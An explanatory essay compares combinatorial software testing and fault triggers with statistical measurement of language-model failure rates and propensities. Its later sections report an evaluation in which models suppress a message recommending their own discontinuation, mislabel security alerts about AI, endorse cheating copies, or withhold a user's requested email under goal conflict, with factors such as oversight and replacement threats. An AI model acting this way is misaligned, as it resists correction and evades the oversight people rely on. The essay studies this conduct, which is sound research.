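# Software Faults and Language Model Tendencies: What Counts as a Triggering Interaction

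## Faults, triggers, failure rates and odds

Combinatorial testing checks software by running it on a small, systematically chosen set of combinations of settings or inputs, because running every combination would take too long. It is based on the idea that programs fail because of defects in their code that do harm only when certain values occur together. Researchers have recently begun to use combinatorial testing to assess large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Many of these models' failures fit this idea badly. A model that receives the same text twice may misbehave once and behave properly once, and a change in its instructions may make the misbehavior more or less frequent without eliminating it or making it certain.

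### Faults and the combinations that trigger them

Software engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the definitions of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. An error is a mistake that a developer makes, such as misreading the specification. A fault is the resulting difference between the program and one that implements the specification correctly. A failure is a wrong result when the program runs. One fault may produce many failures or none, depending on the inputs and the path that execution takes through the code.

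Comparing software with language models requires slightly wider meanings of "fault" and "failure". From here on, a fault is a defect in a program's code or configuration that can cause wrong behavior, and a failure is any observed wrong behavior, whatever its cause. The definition of failure leaves open whether a fault caused it, because that is one of the points in dispute.

Suppose a small backup program has three on/off settings: compression, encryption and notification (an email when the backup finishes). Each setting is a parameter, "on" and "off" are its values, and a configuration gives every parameter a value, so the program has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. The lines of code that encrypt a compressed file use the wrong file length and cut off the end of the backup, which makes it useless. Those lines run whenever compression and encryption are both on, and only then. Notification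 can be on or off without affecting the fault, so two of the eight configurations fail.

The pair "compression on, encryption on" is the triggering interaction, meaning a set of parameter values that together make a fault produce a failure. It is also a minimal failing combination, because turning off either setting makes the failure disappear. Testers call it a 2-way interaction because it involves two parameters; a t-way interaction is a combination of specific values of t parameters. Kuhn and colleagues give a code example with the same structure, in which the faulty line sits inside two nested conditions, so the program reaches it only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300.

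A tester who does not know where the fault lies could run all eight configurations, but four are enough to catch any fault that two values trigger:

| Test | Compression | Encryption | Notification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | passes |
| 2 | off | on | on | passes |
| 3 | on | off | on | passes |
| 4 | on | on | off | fails |

Any two of the setting columns contain all four possible pairs of values. A set of tests in which every t-way combination of values appears at least once is called a covering array, and here t = 2. Larger combinations may be missing. If the fault had required all three settings to be on, all four tests would have passed, and only the full set of eight would have exposed it.

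Testers accept that risk because one or two values were usually enough to trigger the failures that NIST and others have studied, and failures that need larger combinations are steadily rarer. The saving is trivial for three settings, but ten on/off settings have 1,024 configurations, and Kuhn and colleagues show an array of 13 tests that contains every 3-way combination. Real programs also rule out some configurations. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a system with four parameters has 36 configurations, a constraint forbids two of them, and nine tests cover every permitted pair among the remaining 34. The number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n parameters with v values each, so raising t adds far more tests than adding parameters does.

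All this assumes that a tester can learn what a configuration does from one run. The backup program meets this condition because it fails every time compression and encryption are both on, and this fault never occurs otherwise. The tester must still be able to recognize a wrong result. This difficulty is known in software testing as the oracle problem, and it also arises with language models.

### How a language model produces an answer

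A language model takes in a piece of text, called its context, and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

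The context usually holds more than the user's question. Developers put a system prompt before it, which sets the model's role and tells it how to behave. In the textbook's example, an instruction to answer concisely and correctly precedes a question about the capital of France, and the model receives both as one string. System prompts can be long, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. An instruction is therefore more text for the model to continue. Adding one changes the context, and so the network's activity and the probabilities of the possible continuations, but leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged.

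The software can always pick the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding, and then the same model with the same context will generate the same string each time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the results tend to be generic and repetitive, and that most systems instead sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. In their textbook's four-word example, the top word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1.

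With sampling, the same context can lead to different answers. The differences compound because each token becomes part of the context for everything after it. A reply that happens to begin with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal, while one that begins with "Sure" may continue differently. A tester who sends the same request a hundred times may therefore see a failure in only three of the replies.

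### Failure rates and propensities

A request to a language model is naturally described by its failure rate, the probability of a failure in a given context. Testers estimate this rate by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity the "elicitation probability". They observe that any single output either shows a behavior or does not, whereas the probability that a fixed query elicits the behavior is continuous. Many of the queries they measured had small but nonzero rates, often below 1%. A model can therefore occasionally provide harmful instructions in response to a request it nearly always refuses.

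Small failure rates are easy to miss. At a rate of 1%, twenty runs will contain no failures about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so twenty clean runs are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. Over a hundred runs, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, and a public model receives so many requests that some failures are close to certain.

A rate can also arise without any randomness in the sampling. *TCARD* (2026), a paper on the statistical design of prompt tests, treated a prompt as 15 components, each present or absent, such as a request to reason in steps or to check the answer. It ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and recorded the percentage of 200 mathematics problems that the model solved with each prompt. Each combination of prompt and problem has a fixed outcome, so the percentage reflects variation across problems. A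 reported failure rate may therefore describe repeated draws from one context or an average over many contexts. An average of 3% could mean that every problem fails occasionally or that 3% of the problems always fail.

Both kinds of study need a baseline, which is the failure rate when none of the studied factors is present. For the backup program, that is the failure rate with everything off. A baseline has to be planned for, and the *TCARD* designs didn't include one. Every prompt in them contained exactly three of the fifteen components, so the designs only compared such prompts with one another.

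A failure rate describes a model in a particular context. The usual word for what a model brings to all its contexts is propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In this report, a propensity is how strongly a model tends toward a behavior, as shown by how often it behaves that way across contexts. Philosophers use an older and more general term, disposition, for a tendency to behave in some way under some conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model may likewise have a propensity to flatter its users even while it answers a question about train times without flattering anyone.

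Propensities can't be observed directly, and a single average is a rough guide to one. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual aggregate scores because they depend on the mix of situations in the test set. The same model will score higher on a set with more tempting situations.

### Odds and log-odds

If one instruction raises a model's failure rate from 1% to 5%, and another raises the rate of a different failure from 50% to 54%, each adds four percentage points, but the first makes its failure five times as common while the second hardly changes how often its failure occurs. Also, no instruction can add four points to a rate of 98%. For these reasons, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measures the effect of a change in context by the change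 in the odds.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A failure rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 96% means odds of 0.96/0.04 = 24. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. An odds ratio is the odds of failure in one context divided by the odds in another. If adding an instruction doubles the odds, the odds ratio is 2. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they range from minus infinity for a rate of 0% to plus infinity for 100%.

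The same doubling looks very different at different starting points:

| Failure rate before | Odds | Log-odds | Odds after doubling | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 | 0.0202 | about 2% |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.94 | 0.1053 | about 9.5% |
| 33.3% | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 96% | 24 | 3.18 | 48 | about 98% |

The log-odds rise by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, in every row. The failure rate rises by one percentage point in the first row and by nearly seventeen in the third and fourth. At the bottom of the table, the change is easier to see in the share of correct answers, which halves from 4% to 2%.

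An odds ratio of 2 means roughly "twice as often" when failures are rare. Järviniemi and colleagues offer this as a loose reading, but it is inaccurate for common failures. A rise from 33.3% to 50%, for example, has an odds ratio of 2, but the rate increases by only half. *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research*, an article on medical statistics, puts the limit at about 10%, below which the odds ratio is a good estimate of the ratio of rates. Its example of kidney and urinary stones in patients with and without obesity is near that limit, with rates of about 11% and 6%. The odds ratio is 1.94, and the ratio of rates is about 1.83.

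Log-odds also give a simple way to write down the joint effect of several factors. Järviniemi and colleagues fit an equation of this form, known as logistic regression:

log-odds of failure = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Each c is the contribution of one feature of the context, such as whether the instructions give the model a goal. For on/off factors that contribute nothing when off, b is the log-odds of the baseline and each c is the logarithm of that factor's odds ratio. These factors are additive on the log-odds scale, meaning each multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever other factors are present. From a baseline of 1%, one factor that doubles the odds raises the rate to about 2%, and a second raises it to about 3.9%. Additivity is an assumption of the equation, and measurements can contradict it.

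### What a trigger could be when conditions change a rate

Like the backup program with its three settings, a language model with three optional instructions in its system prompt has eight configurations. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline failure rate is 1% and that each instruction doubles the odds of failure. The failure then occurs in all eight configurations, including the one with every instruction off. With all three on, the failure rate is about 7.5%, so the model still behaves properly more than nine times in ten.

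The four tests of the covering array no longer reliably expose the failure or identify its cause. If each is run once, all four will pass about 88% of the time. If test 4 fails, its pair of instructions need not be responsible, because any of the four tests could have failed. No instruction or pair of instructions is necessary or sufficient for the failure. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes a related gap in existing combinatorial methods for such systems, which are designed for diverse inputs and coverage and do not model how interactions affect behavior.

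For the backup program, a trigger is a combination of conditions that switches a failure on. When each condition only changes a failure rate, what counts as a trigger depends on what a failure is, and there are three views of that. In combinatorial testing, a defect causes a failure when particular values coincide. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example condition "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". Many who study language models instead treat a failure as the expression of a tendency, which instructions and other context make stronger or weaker. The third view is that both kinds of failure occur in both kinds of system, so some programs fail only now and then and some models fail almost whenever a particular condition is present.

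## The view that a failure is a defect fired by a combination of values

On this view, whether a program fails is a function of its configuration. For a configuration x and a triggering interaction T,

fail(x) = 1 if x contains T, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 stands for a failure and 0 for correct behavior. A configuration contains T when it gives each parameter in T the value that T specifies. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, used the example of a microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. They call the number of conditions that must hold together for a failure to occur the failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number, and for the oven it is 2. The faulty code might look like this:

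```
if power == HIGH and minutes == 20:
    level = heat_table[21]    # should be heat_table[20]
```

Suppose the oven has three power levels, ten possible times, and a light and a turntable that can each be on or off. That makes 3 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 120 configurations. T fixes the power and the time and leaves the light and the turntable free, so four of the 120 fail.

A program may have several faults, each with its own trigger. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) state the general model, in which a test fails if and only if it contains at least one faulty interaction.

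The formula rests on four assumptions. The outcome is yes or no, so a given configuration of the oven can't fail in 3% of attempts. The same configuration always gives the same outcome, because the function depends only on x. Every configuration that contains T fails. The parameters outside T make no difference, so the light and the turntable can't cause or prevent this failure.

The last two assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Suppose the oven also has a child lock that keeps the faulty line from running, so some configurations with high power and 20 minutes work. The formula still holds once the tester adds the lock to the trigger. The full T is high power, 20 minutes and the lock off, and the FTFI number is 3. Any program with a finite number of configurations fits the model as long as each configuration always passes or always fails, because a tester could list every failing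 configuration in full as a trigger of its own. Such a list would not help with testing. The formula is useful when triggers are short, and the best evidence for this view is that they usually are.

### How many conditions a failure needs

For the NASA evidence, Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large distributed system at the Goddard Space Flight Center. The system gathered and stored scientific data. The reports described how each fault was found and how the developers resolved it. A single value triggered about two thirds of the failures, one or two values triggered 93%, and no failure needed more than four.

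An earlier study by Wallace and Kuhn covered 15 years of medical device recalls in US Food and Drug Administration records. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices had enough information recorded to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of those 109 flaws. Three recalls involved more than two conditions, and the most complex involved four. The FTFI numbers of the other 233 are unknown.

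Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, counted the conditions described in each of several hundred reports from the public bug databases of two open-source programs. They read 194 reports on the Mozilla web browser, all those marked as verified, fixed and critical, and 171 on the Apache web server. One browser bug left a "subscribe" window blank until the user entered a search term, and they counted one condition, that the window was open. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a similar example from the server, which failed when a file name exceeded a certain length.

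The NIST tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues combines these results with two more sets of data, on network security software and on an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The table gives the percentage of failures that a given number of conditions, or fewer, can trigger:

| Software | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
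| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance (seeded faults) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers deliberately put the faults in the collision-avoidance module, while those in the other rows arose naturally. All the rows follow what NIST calls the interaction rule, that single values and pairs trigger most failures and larger combinations trigger progressively fewer. The programs still differ considerably. Testing every pair would have found nearly all the medical device flaws but only 62% of the failures in network security software. No failure in the table needed more than six conditions, and according to NIST's web page *Combinatorial testing*, last updated in June 2025, nobody has since found a failure that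 needs more.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe two well-known failures as triggered by a single condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost when a numerical conversion in its software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4. The warship USS Yorktown was disabled when a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that brought down its local network.

These data probably leave out failures that come and go without an identifiable cause, because a failure was counted only if someone had described it well enough for the researchers to list its conditions. For the browser, the developers also had to have verified and fixed it. Kuhn and Reilly add that they don't know how thoroughly anyone had tested the programs, so the reports may contain mainly the bugs that were easiest to find. The figures are good evidence that reproducible software failures usually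 depend on only a few conditions, but much weaker evidence about what share of all software failures is reproducible.

The way programs branch offers an explanation for the pattern. Statements such as "if" and "while" determine which lines a program runs, and a fault inside a branch does harm only when the branch's condition holds. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues reports on 7,685 such conditions in the software of five airborne systems. About 74% involved a single variable, 94% at most two and 98% at most three, although one involved 19. If most branches depend on few variables, most faults inside them will be triggered by the values of only a few variables.

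The failures in the NASA system follow nearly the same distribution as these branches, while those in the browser, the server and the network software needed more conditions. The tutorial suggests that this is because testing and use remove the easy faults first, leaving those with longer triggers. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) presents a mathematical model along these lines. From assumptions about how many variables branches involve and what proportion of combinations testers have already tried, the model closely reproduces the observed figures. The medical devices do not fit this explanation well. They were finished products in use, so their remaining faults should have had long triggers, yet 97% needed no more than two conditions. The 2004 study had also noted that failures in released products were no harder to trigger than failures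 in software under development.

### Testing every combination up to a given size

If no fault in a program needs more than n conditions, tests that contain every n-way combination will expose every fault. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that such testing is effectively exhaustive when each parameter has a few discrete values. This conclusion depends on the assumptions behind the formula. The triggering combination T produces a failure whatever the other settings are, so one test that contains T is enough. The outcome also repeats, so the tester needs to run that test only once.

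The method is practical because every test covers many combinations. The researchers give the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ configurations. Each test covers 4,845 four-way combinations, one for each way to choose four of the inputs. There are 48,450,000 such combinations in total, so 10,000 tests would be enough if no combination appeared twice. Some repetition is unavoidable, and the researchers estimate that about 20,000 tests would do. One existing tool needed only 180 tests to cover every two-way combination.

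Testers can't know n in advance, so the 2004 study proposes estimating it from the history of similar programs. For example, if no failure in a certain type of application has ever required more than four conditions, testers of a new application of that type could cover all 5-way combinations. The study recommends covering combinations of four to six values, depending on how dependable the software has to be. Many parameters, such as a temperature or a file size, have too many values to try them all. Testers then divide the range into classes and assume that the program treats all values in a class alike. The researchers call this kind of testing "pseudoexhaustive" rather than "exhaustive".

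In 2008, Kuhn and colleagues described a trial of the method on the collision-avoidance module of a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The module has 12 parameters with two to ten values each, which makes 460,800 configurations. Researchers at Siemens had produced 41 faulty versions of it, about two thirds of which contained a single change, such as ">" in place of ">=". Covering all combinations of two to six values took 17,000 tests, less than 4% of the configurations. Tests of all pairs of values exposed 53% of the faults, and tests of combinations of up to five values exposed all of them.

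To deal with the oracle problem, the researchers wrote a formal mathematical model of the module and used a program called a model checker to derive the correct output for each test. Writing the model took time and expertise, but generating and running all 17,000 tests took only a few minutes. The method clearly succeeded, though only on one medium-sized module with small, deliberately inserted mistakes. NIST says several studies have found that 4-way to 6-way testing detected every fault that exhaustive testing found, but it cautions that this does not guarantee finding all defects.

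### From a failing test to a repair

A failing test contains many combinations, and the tester has to work out which one is the trigger. Of the backup program's four tests, only test 4 failed, with compression and encryption on and notification off. No single value can be the trigger, because each of the three also appears in a test that passed. That leaves the three pairs in test 4 and the combination of all three values. The covering array contains each of those pairs only once, so the tester can't tell from its results which combination is the trigger.

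The tester can find the trigger by starting from test 4 and changing one setting at a time. The backup works if compression or encryption is turned off, but still fails if notification is turned on. Compression and encryption are therefore both necessary, notification is irrelevant, and "compression on, encryption on" is the minimal failing combination. If a failing test contains two separate triggers, changing one setting may not stop the failure, and the tester has to change several together. The procedure also assumes that a test gives the same result every time it is run. If the backup had succeeded by chance when notification was on, the tester would have wrongly added "notification off" to the trigger.

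Sometimes testers have to choose all their tests in advance. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) covers locating arrays, which are designed for this situation. In a locating array, each possible trigger appears in a different subset of the tests, so the trigger can be identified from which tests fail. The paper gives an example with seven tests of four on/off parameters. The pair "parameter 1 off, parameter 3 off" appears in tests 4 and 5, while "parameter 2 on, parameter 4 off" appears in tests 1 and 2. If tests 4 and 5 fail and the others pass, the trigger is parameters 1 and 3 both being off. This inference is valid only if the program has a single trigger and that trigger is a pair.

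Jin and colleagues compare the sizes of several kinds of test array for an online shopping app with three order totals, two destinations, three delivery speeds and four payment methods, which give 72 configurations. Thirteen tests are enough to include every pair of values, and a locating array that can identify one faulty pair has 19 tests. Their detecting array has 24 tests, and every harmless pair appears in at least one test that does not contain the faulty pair. That test passes, which shows that the pair is harmless. Even if the program has more faults than expected, a tester will never mistake a faulty pair for a harmless one, because every test that contains a faulty pair fails.

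Finding several triggers at once is much harder. Dougherty and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 parameters of three values each has 1,710 pairs of values. To identify any two faulty pairs, the designer of an array has to compare more than a trillion possibilities. They also consider systems that don't always give the same result. Their arrays can require the failure patterns of any two candidate triggers to differ in at least a chosen number of tests, which they call the separation. If the patterns differ in three tests, the true trigger is still the closest match after a single wrong result. This makes the method more tolerant of noise, but Dougherty and colleagues still treat each combination as either faulty or not, with noise affecting only the test results.

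Once the tester has the trigger, a programmer can look for the code that goes wrong under those conditions. Many triggers may lead to the same faulty code. In the tutorial's code example, every pressure below 10 forms a failing pair with every volume above 300, but only one piece of code is faulty. Kuhn and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary debugging to anyone who has the source code, since the repair has to be made there anyway.

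The repair removes the failure from every configuration that contains T. In the microwave example, changing 21 to 20 corrects all four failing configurations, including any untested ones, because the wrong number was the only reason they failed. The other 116 configurations never run that line and behave as they did before. This helped the developers of the NASA system, which ran at several sites. They corrected a fault first at the site where it was found and then sent the correction to all sites in a new release.

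### Limits of the method

These studies describe several limits of the approach. The formula treats a configuration as an unordered set of values, but some failures depend on the sequence of events. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, for example, failed after a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may be less effective for real-time software, which has to respond to events as they happen. Such failures can also be hard to reproduce, which conflicts with the assumption that outcomes repeat.

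Values on a continuous scale cause a different problem, because testers have to guess which values the program treats alike. If a tester of the microwave assumed that all times above 15 minutes were equivalent and used 30 minutes to represent them, no number of tests would reveal the fault at 20 minutes.

The condition counts are also uncertain. Kuhn and Reilly note that the server reports often list many configuration settings, of which perhaps only one or two mattered, so some FTFI numbers may be too high. They also note that others may be too low, because a report may name one function as the cause when that function sets several conditions internally. Some server reports identify only the web page that caused the failure, not what on the page was responsible. The limit of six conditions therefore comes from reading bug reports, and it might shift somewhat if someone reproduced each failure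 and removed the conditions one by one.

I find the following difficulty more serious.

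## The view that a failure is a tendency that context raises or lowers

The yes-or-no formula used in combinatorial testing cannot describe a language model that fails in 6 out of 100 runs with exactly the same context. The microwave's tester could fix the formula by adding the child lock to the trigger, but here the failing and successful runs have every condition in common. They differ only in the random draws that picked the tokens, and adding those draws to the trigger would not help anyone predict the next run.

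Järviniemi and colleagues instead think of a language model as having many latent (hidden) properties, such as a propensity to preserve itself or interfere with procedures people have set up. On this view, each answer is evidence about these properties, and a tendency that an instruction strengthens or weakens also appears at some rate in other contexts.

The view is attractive mainly because it makes predictions about untested contexts. Knowing a triggering interaction lets a tester predict failures only in configurations that contain it. But a model with a propensity to protect itself should interfere more with people's plans whenever those plans threaten its existence, whether through a shutdown command or a memo that recommends replacing it. The propensity is more than a label for observed failures only if the same conditions push the failure rate in the same direction across many models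 and situations.

### An experiment with twelve factors

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this on 23 models from four developers. They built eleven test environments from six basic scenarios, each of which gives the model a chance to do something its users or operators would disapprove of. An assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. A spam filter can classify a security alert about an AI as spam. A model that reviews the work of its own copies can recommend deploying them even though they cheated on their tasks.

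The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" and avoid the word "misaligned", which would imply that the model's values differ from people's. They consider that only one possible explanation. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each run matched a written description of the particular act, such as the assistant suppressing that message.

They varied twelve factors, although seven of the eleven environments left out between one and three of them:

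| Factor | What varied | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | 2 |
| Goal conflict | whether that goal clashes with what the people involved want | 2 |
| Threat | replacement of the model, some other threat, or none | 3 |
| Oversight | whether a person will apparently review the model's actions | 2 |
| Efficacy | whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose | 2 |
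| Reasoning privacy | who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | 8 |
| Misalignment instruction | from encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage | 5 |
| Independence instruction | from acting alone to deferring to people | 5 |
| Reasoning instruction | how to think the task through | 6 |
| Filler | how much irrelevant material the context contains | 2 |
| Date | when the scenario takes place | 8 |
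| Reasoning tag | the label that encloses the model's reasoning | 8 |

The researchers call the first six factors strategic. They chose these factors with the instrumental convergence argument in mind, which holds that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation. An agent that reasons this way should care whether it is about to be replaced and whether anyone is watching. The argument implies nothing about the other six factors, which serve as a comparison.

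The four environments that varied all twelve factors have about 7.4 million combinations of values. A few tests could cover all pairs of values, but running each test once would not give a failure rate. The researchers instead chose each factor's value at random, independently of the others, in every run. They collected 628,653 runs, or about 2,500 for each pairing of a model with an environment. The classifier marked 21% of them as failures. That figure does not estimate how often models misbehave, because the team designed the scenarios to produce failures and made some values, such as the presence of a goal conflict, more frequent than others.

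They then fitted a logistic regression, which expresses the additive log-odds equation as a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − c₂(F₂) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ is the value of the first factor in a given run, and c₁(F₁) is the number the regression assigns to that value. Threat has three values, so it gets three numbers. The term b sets the general level but is not strictly a baseline, because a factor such as the date has no "off" value. When the researchers pooled several models or environments, they gave each pair of model and environment its own b and kept the c's the same for all of them. A model that fails often in one environment and rarely in another can therefore contribute to a single estimate of the effect of a goal conflict.

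The method is Bayesian. It starts with a broad assumption about each number, updates it with the data, and produces a range of plausible values. The starting assumption for b centers on −3, which corresponds to a failure rate of just under 5%.

### Why measure effects and not rates

The researchers focus on changes in the failure rate because a rate alone rarely distinguishes between explanations. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a test designed to provoke resistance. It may have a general propensity to preserve itself. But language models are easy to manipulate, and a sufficiently contrived setup might have produced any other behavior just as easily. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can vary whether the setup threatens the model, keep the rest the same, and see whether the model interferes with people's plans more often when threatened.

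The other example concerns training. If a newly trained model interferes with shutdowns less often than older ones, it may care less about its own survival, or it may have become more reluctant to disturb any procedure that people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when something that doesn't look like a shutdown threatens the model's survival. One way to help distinguish them is to compare cases where interference could save the model with cases where it could not.

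### What raised and lowered the failure rates

Goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned actions and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Goal instructions and goal conflicts increased failures, as expected, in 92% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a general propensity, since quirks of particular models or environments would have produced more mixed results.

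The 92% covers only cases in which the factor had a statistically significant effect. The team fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 model-environment pairs, and many of those had too few failures to reveal any effect. GPT-5, for example, failed in 30% of runs in one environment and never failed in the other ten. The figure is therefore good evidence about the direction of the effect, but it does not mean that goals have an effect in 92% of models or 92% of situations.

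The other strategic factors gave the view less support. Threats and claims about the privacy of the model's reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of oversight and efficacy were less consistent still. Whether an unsanctioned act would achieve anything made little difference, which counts against the idea that models weigh the consequences of misbehaving. The researchers interpret this as some evidence that models respond more to whatever is prominent in the story. But their hints about efficacy were subtler than their paragraphs about threats and conflicts, and they don't know whether the models understood the hints.

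Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the twelve factors together explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. This share did not clearly change with a model's general capability. The effect of irrelevant filler differed by developer, and more filler was associated with more failures in Anthropic's models and fewer in Meta's.

More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, largely because of results from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in a single environment. In that environment, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips before a colleague places the order. Without a goal conflict, these models almost never failed to send it. Across all runs, Haiku failed in 59%, Sonnet in 53% and Opus in 14%. About three quarters of the runs included a goal conflict, so if nearly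 all the failures occurred in those runs, the failure rates with a conflict were about 79%, 71% and 19%.

For these models, a conflict was close to a necessary condition for the failure, as "compression on" is for the backup program's failure. It was not sufficient, since even Haiku sent the email in about a fifth of the runs with a conflict. The regression can represent this only with an enormous odds ratio, and the effects for these models were too large for the researchers' chart.

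The tendency behind this is less clear. The models often asked the user to confirm or clarify the request before sending anything. In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 weighed the user's request against a system prompt that told it to put business results first and be wary of harm to the company. An assistant that hesitates in this position may be putting its operator's instructions ahead of its user's. Järviniemi and colleagues also consider a harmless explanation plausible, namely that a sharper conflict gives a model better reason to check.

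They repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which the unsanctioned act was arguably defensible. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models and hardly changed for the rest. The effects remained about as consistent in direction. The study thus supports a general tendency to fail more often when models are given goal instructions or face goal conflicts, but gives much weaker support to the idea that this tendency grows with capability.

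### What the equation leaves out

The regression has a coefficient for each value of each factor but none for pairs of values. It therefore assumes that a goal conflict multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount whether or not anyone is watching. Someone trained in combinatorial testing would want to check this assumption, although log-odds may not be the right scale for the check.

In an appendix, Järviniemi and colleagues report one exploratory test of whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when it had no oversight, or when it received particular instructions about reasoning. They found nothing significant and did not look further. They expected interactions to be smaller than the effects of single factors, harder to estimate precisely, and likely to cancel out when averaged over models and environments.

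These are sensible reasons for someone interested in general tendencies. They are less satisfactory for a tester who wants to know which combinations make one particular model fail, because averaging removes the interactions that matter to that tester. The search was also unlikely to find interactions involving efficacy, which had little effect to begin with. The published data would allow a wider search. Since the researchers drew all the factors independently, even the rarest pair of values should occur in about 1,500 runs.

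The equation's fit suggests that such a search could be worthwhile. For a few pairings of a model and an environment, the researchers ran a random selection of configurations 30 times each and estimated each one's failure rate. Knowing those rates would still leave individual outcomes uncertain, but no method based on the configuration could predict them better. On average, the regression captured about half of what was predictable, and only after the researchers added details specific to each environment. With the twelve factors alone, it often captured much less.

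Several things could explain the missing half. Some factors may reinforce or cancel one another. Both versions of the regression also left out other influences. In one environment, for example, a random number determined which transcripts the model had to review, and the researchers think this strongly affected the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The estimates are also imprecise, and one came out above 100%.

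### Propensity as a position on a scale

In a logistic regression, each factor pushes the failure rate up or down, but a tendency can be harmful when it is too weak as well as when it is too strong. A financial assistant will give bad advice if it avoids every risk or takes too many. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore represent a propensity as a position, θ, on a scale that usually runs from about −3 to +3. Each task has an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A model will probably succeed if its θ lies within the band and fail if it lies far outside on either side.

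Their main example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. A model far below −3 is risk-seeking enough to choose the 1% chance of $500, and one above 1 tends to take the certain $10.

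The curve multiplies two logistic functions, one for each limit. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1,

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

The first σ falls toward 0 as θ drops below the lower limit, and the other does so as θ rises above the upper limit. The number a′ sets how steep the sides are, and A scales the curve so that its peak is exactly 1. Without an adjustment, a narrow band would have a low peak, which would imply that even a perfectly placed model must often fail. The researchers avoid this by making the sides steeper when the band is narrow. If r is half the width of the band and a is the steepness for a very wide band, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

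In the example, r = 2. With a = 1, a′ is about 1.65 and A about 1.08, which gives:

| Position θ | Probability of success | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (lower limit) | 0.54 | 46% |
| −1 (middle of the band) | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1 (upper limit) | 0.54 | 46% |
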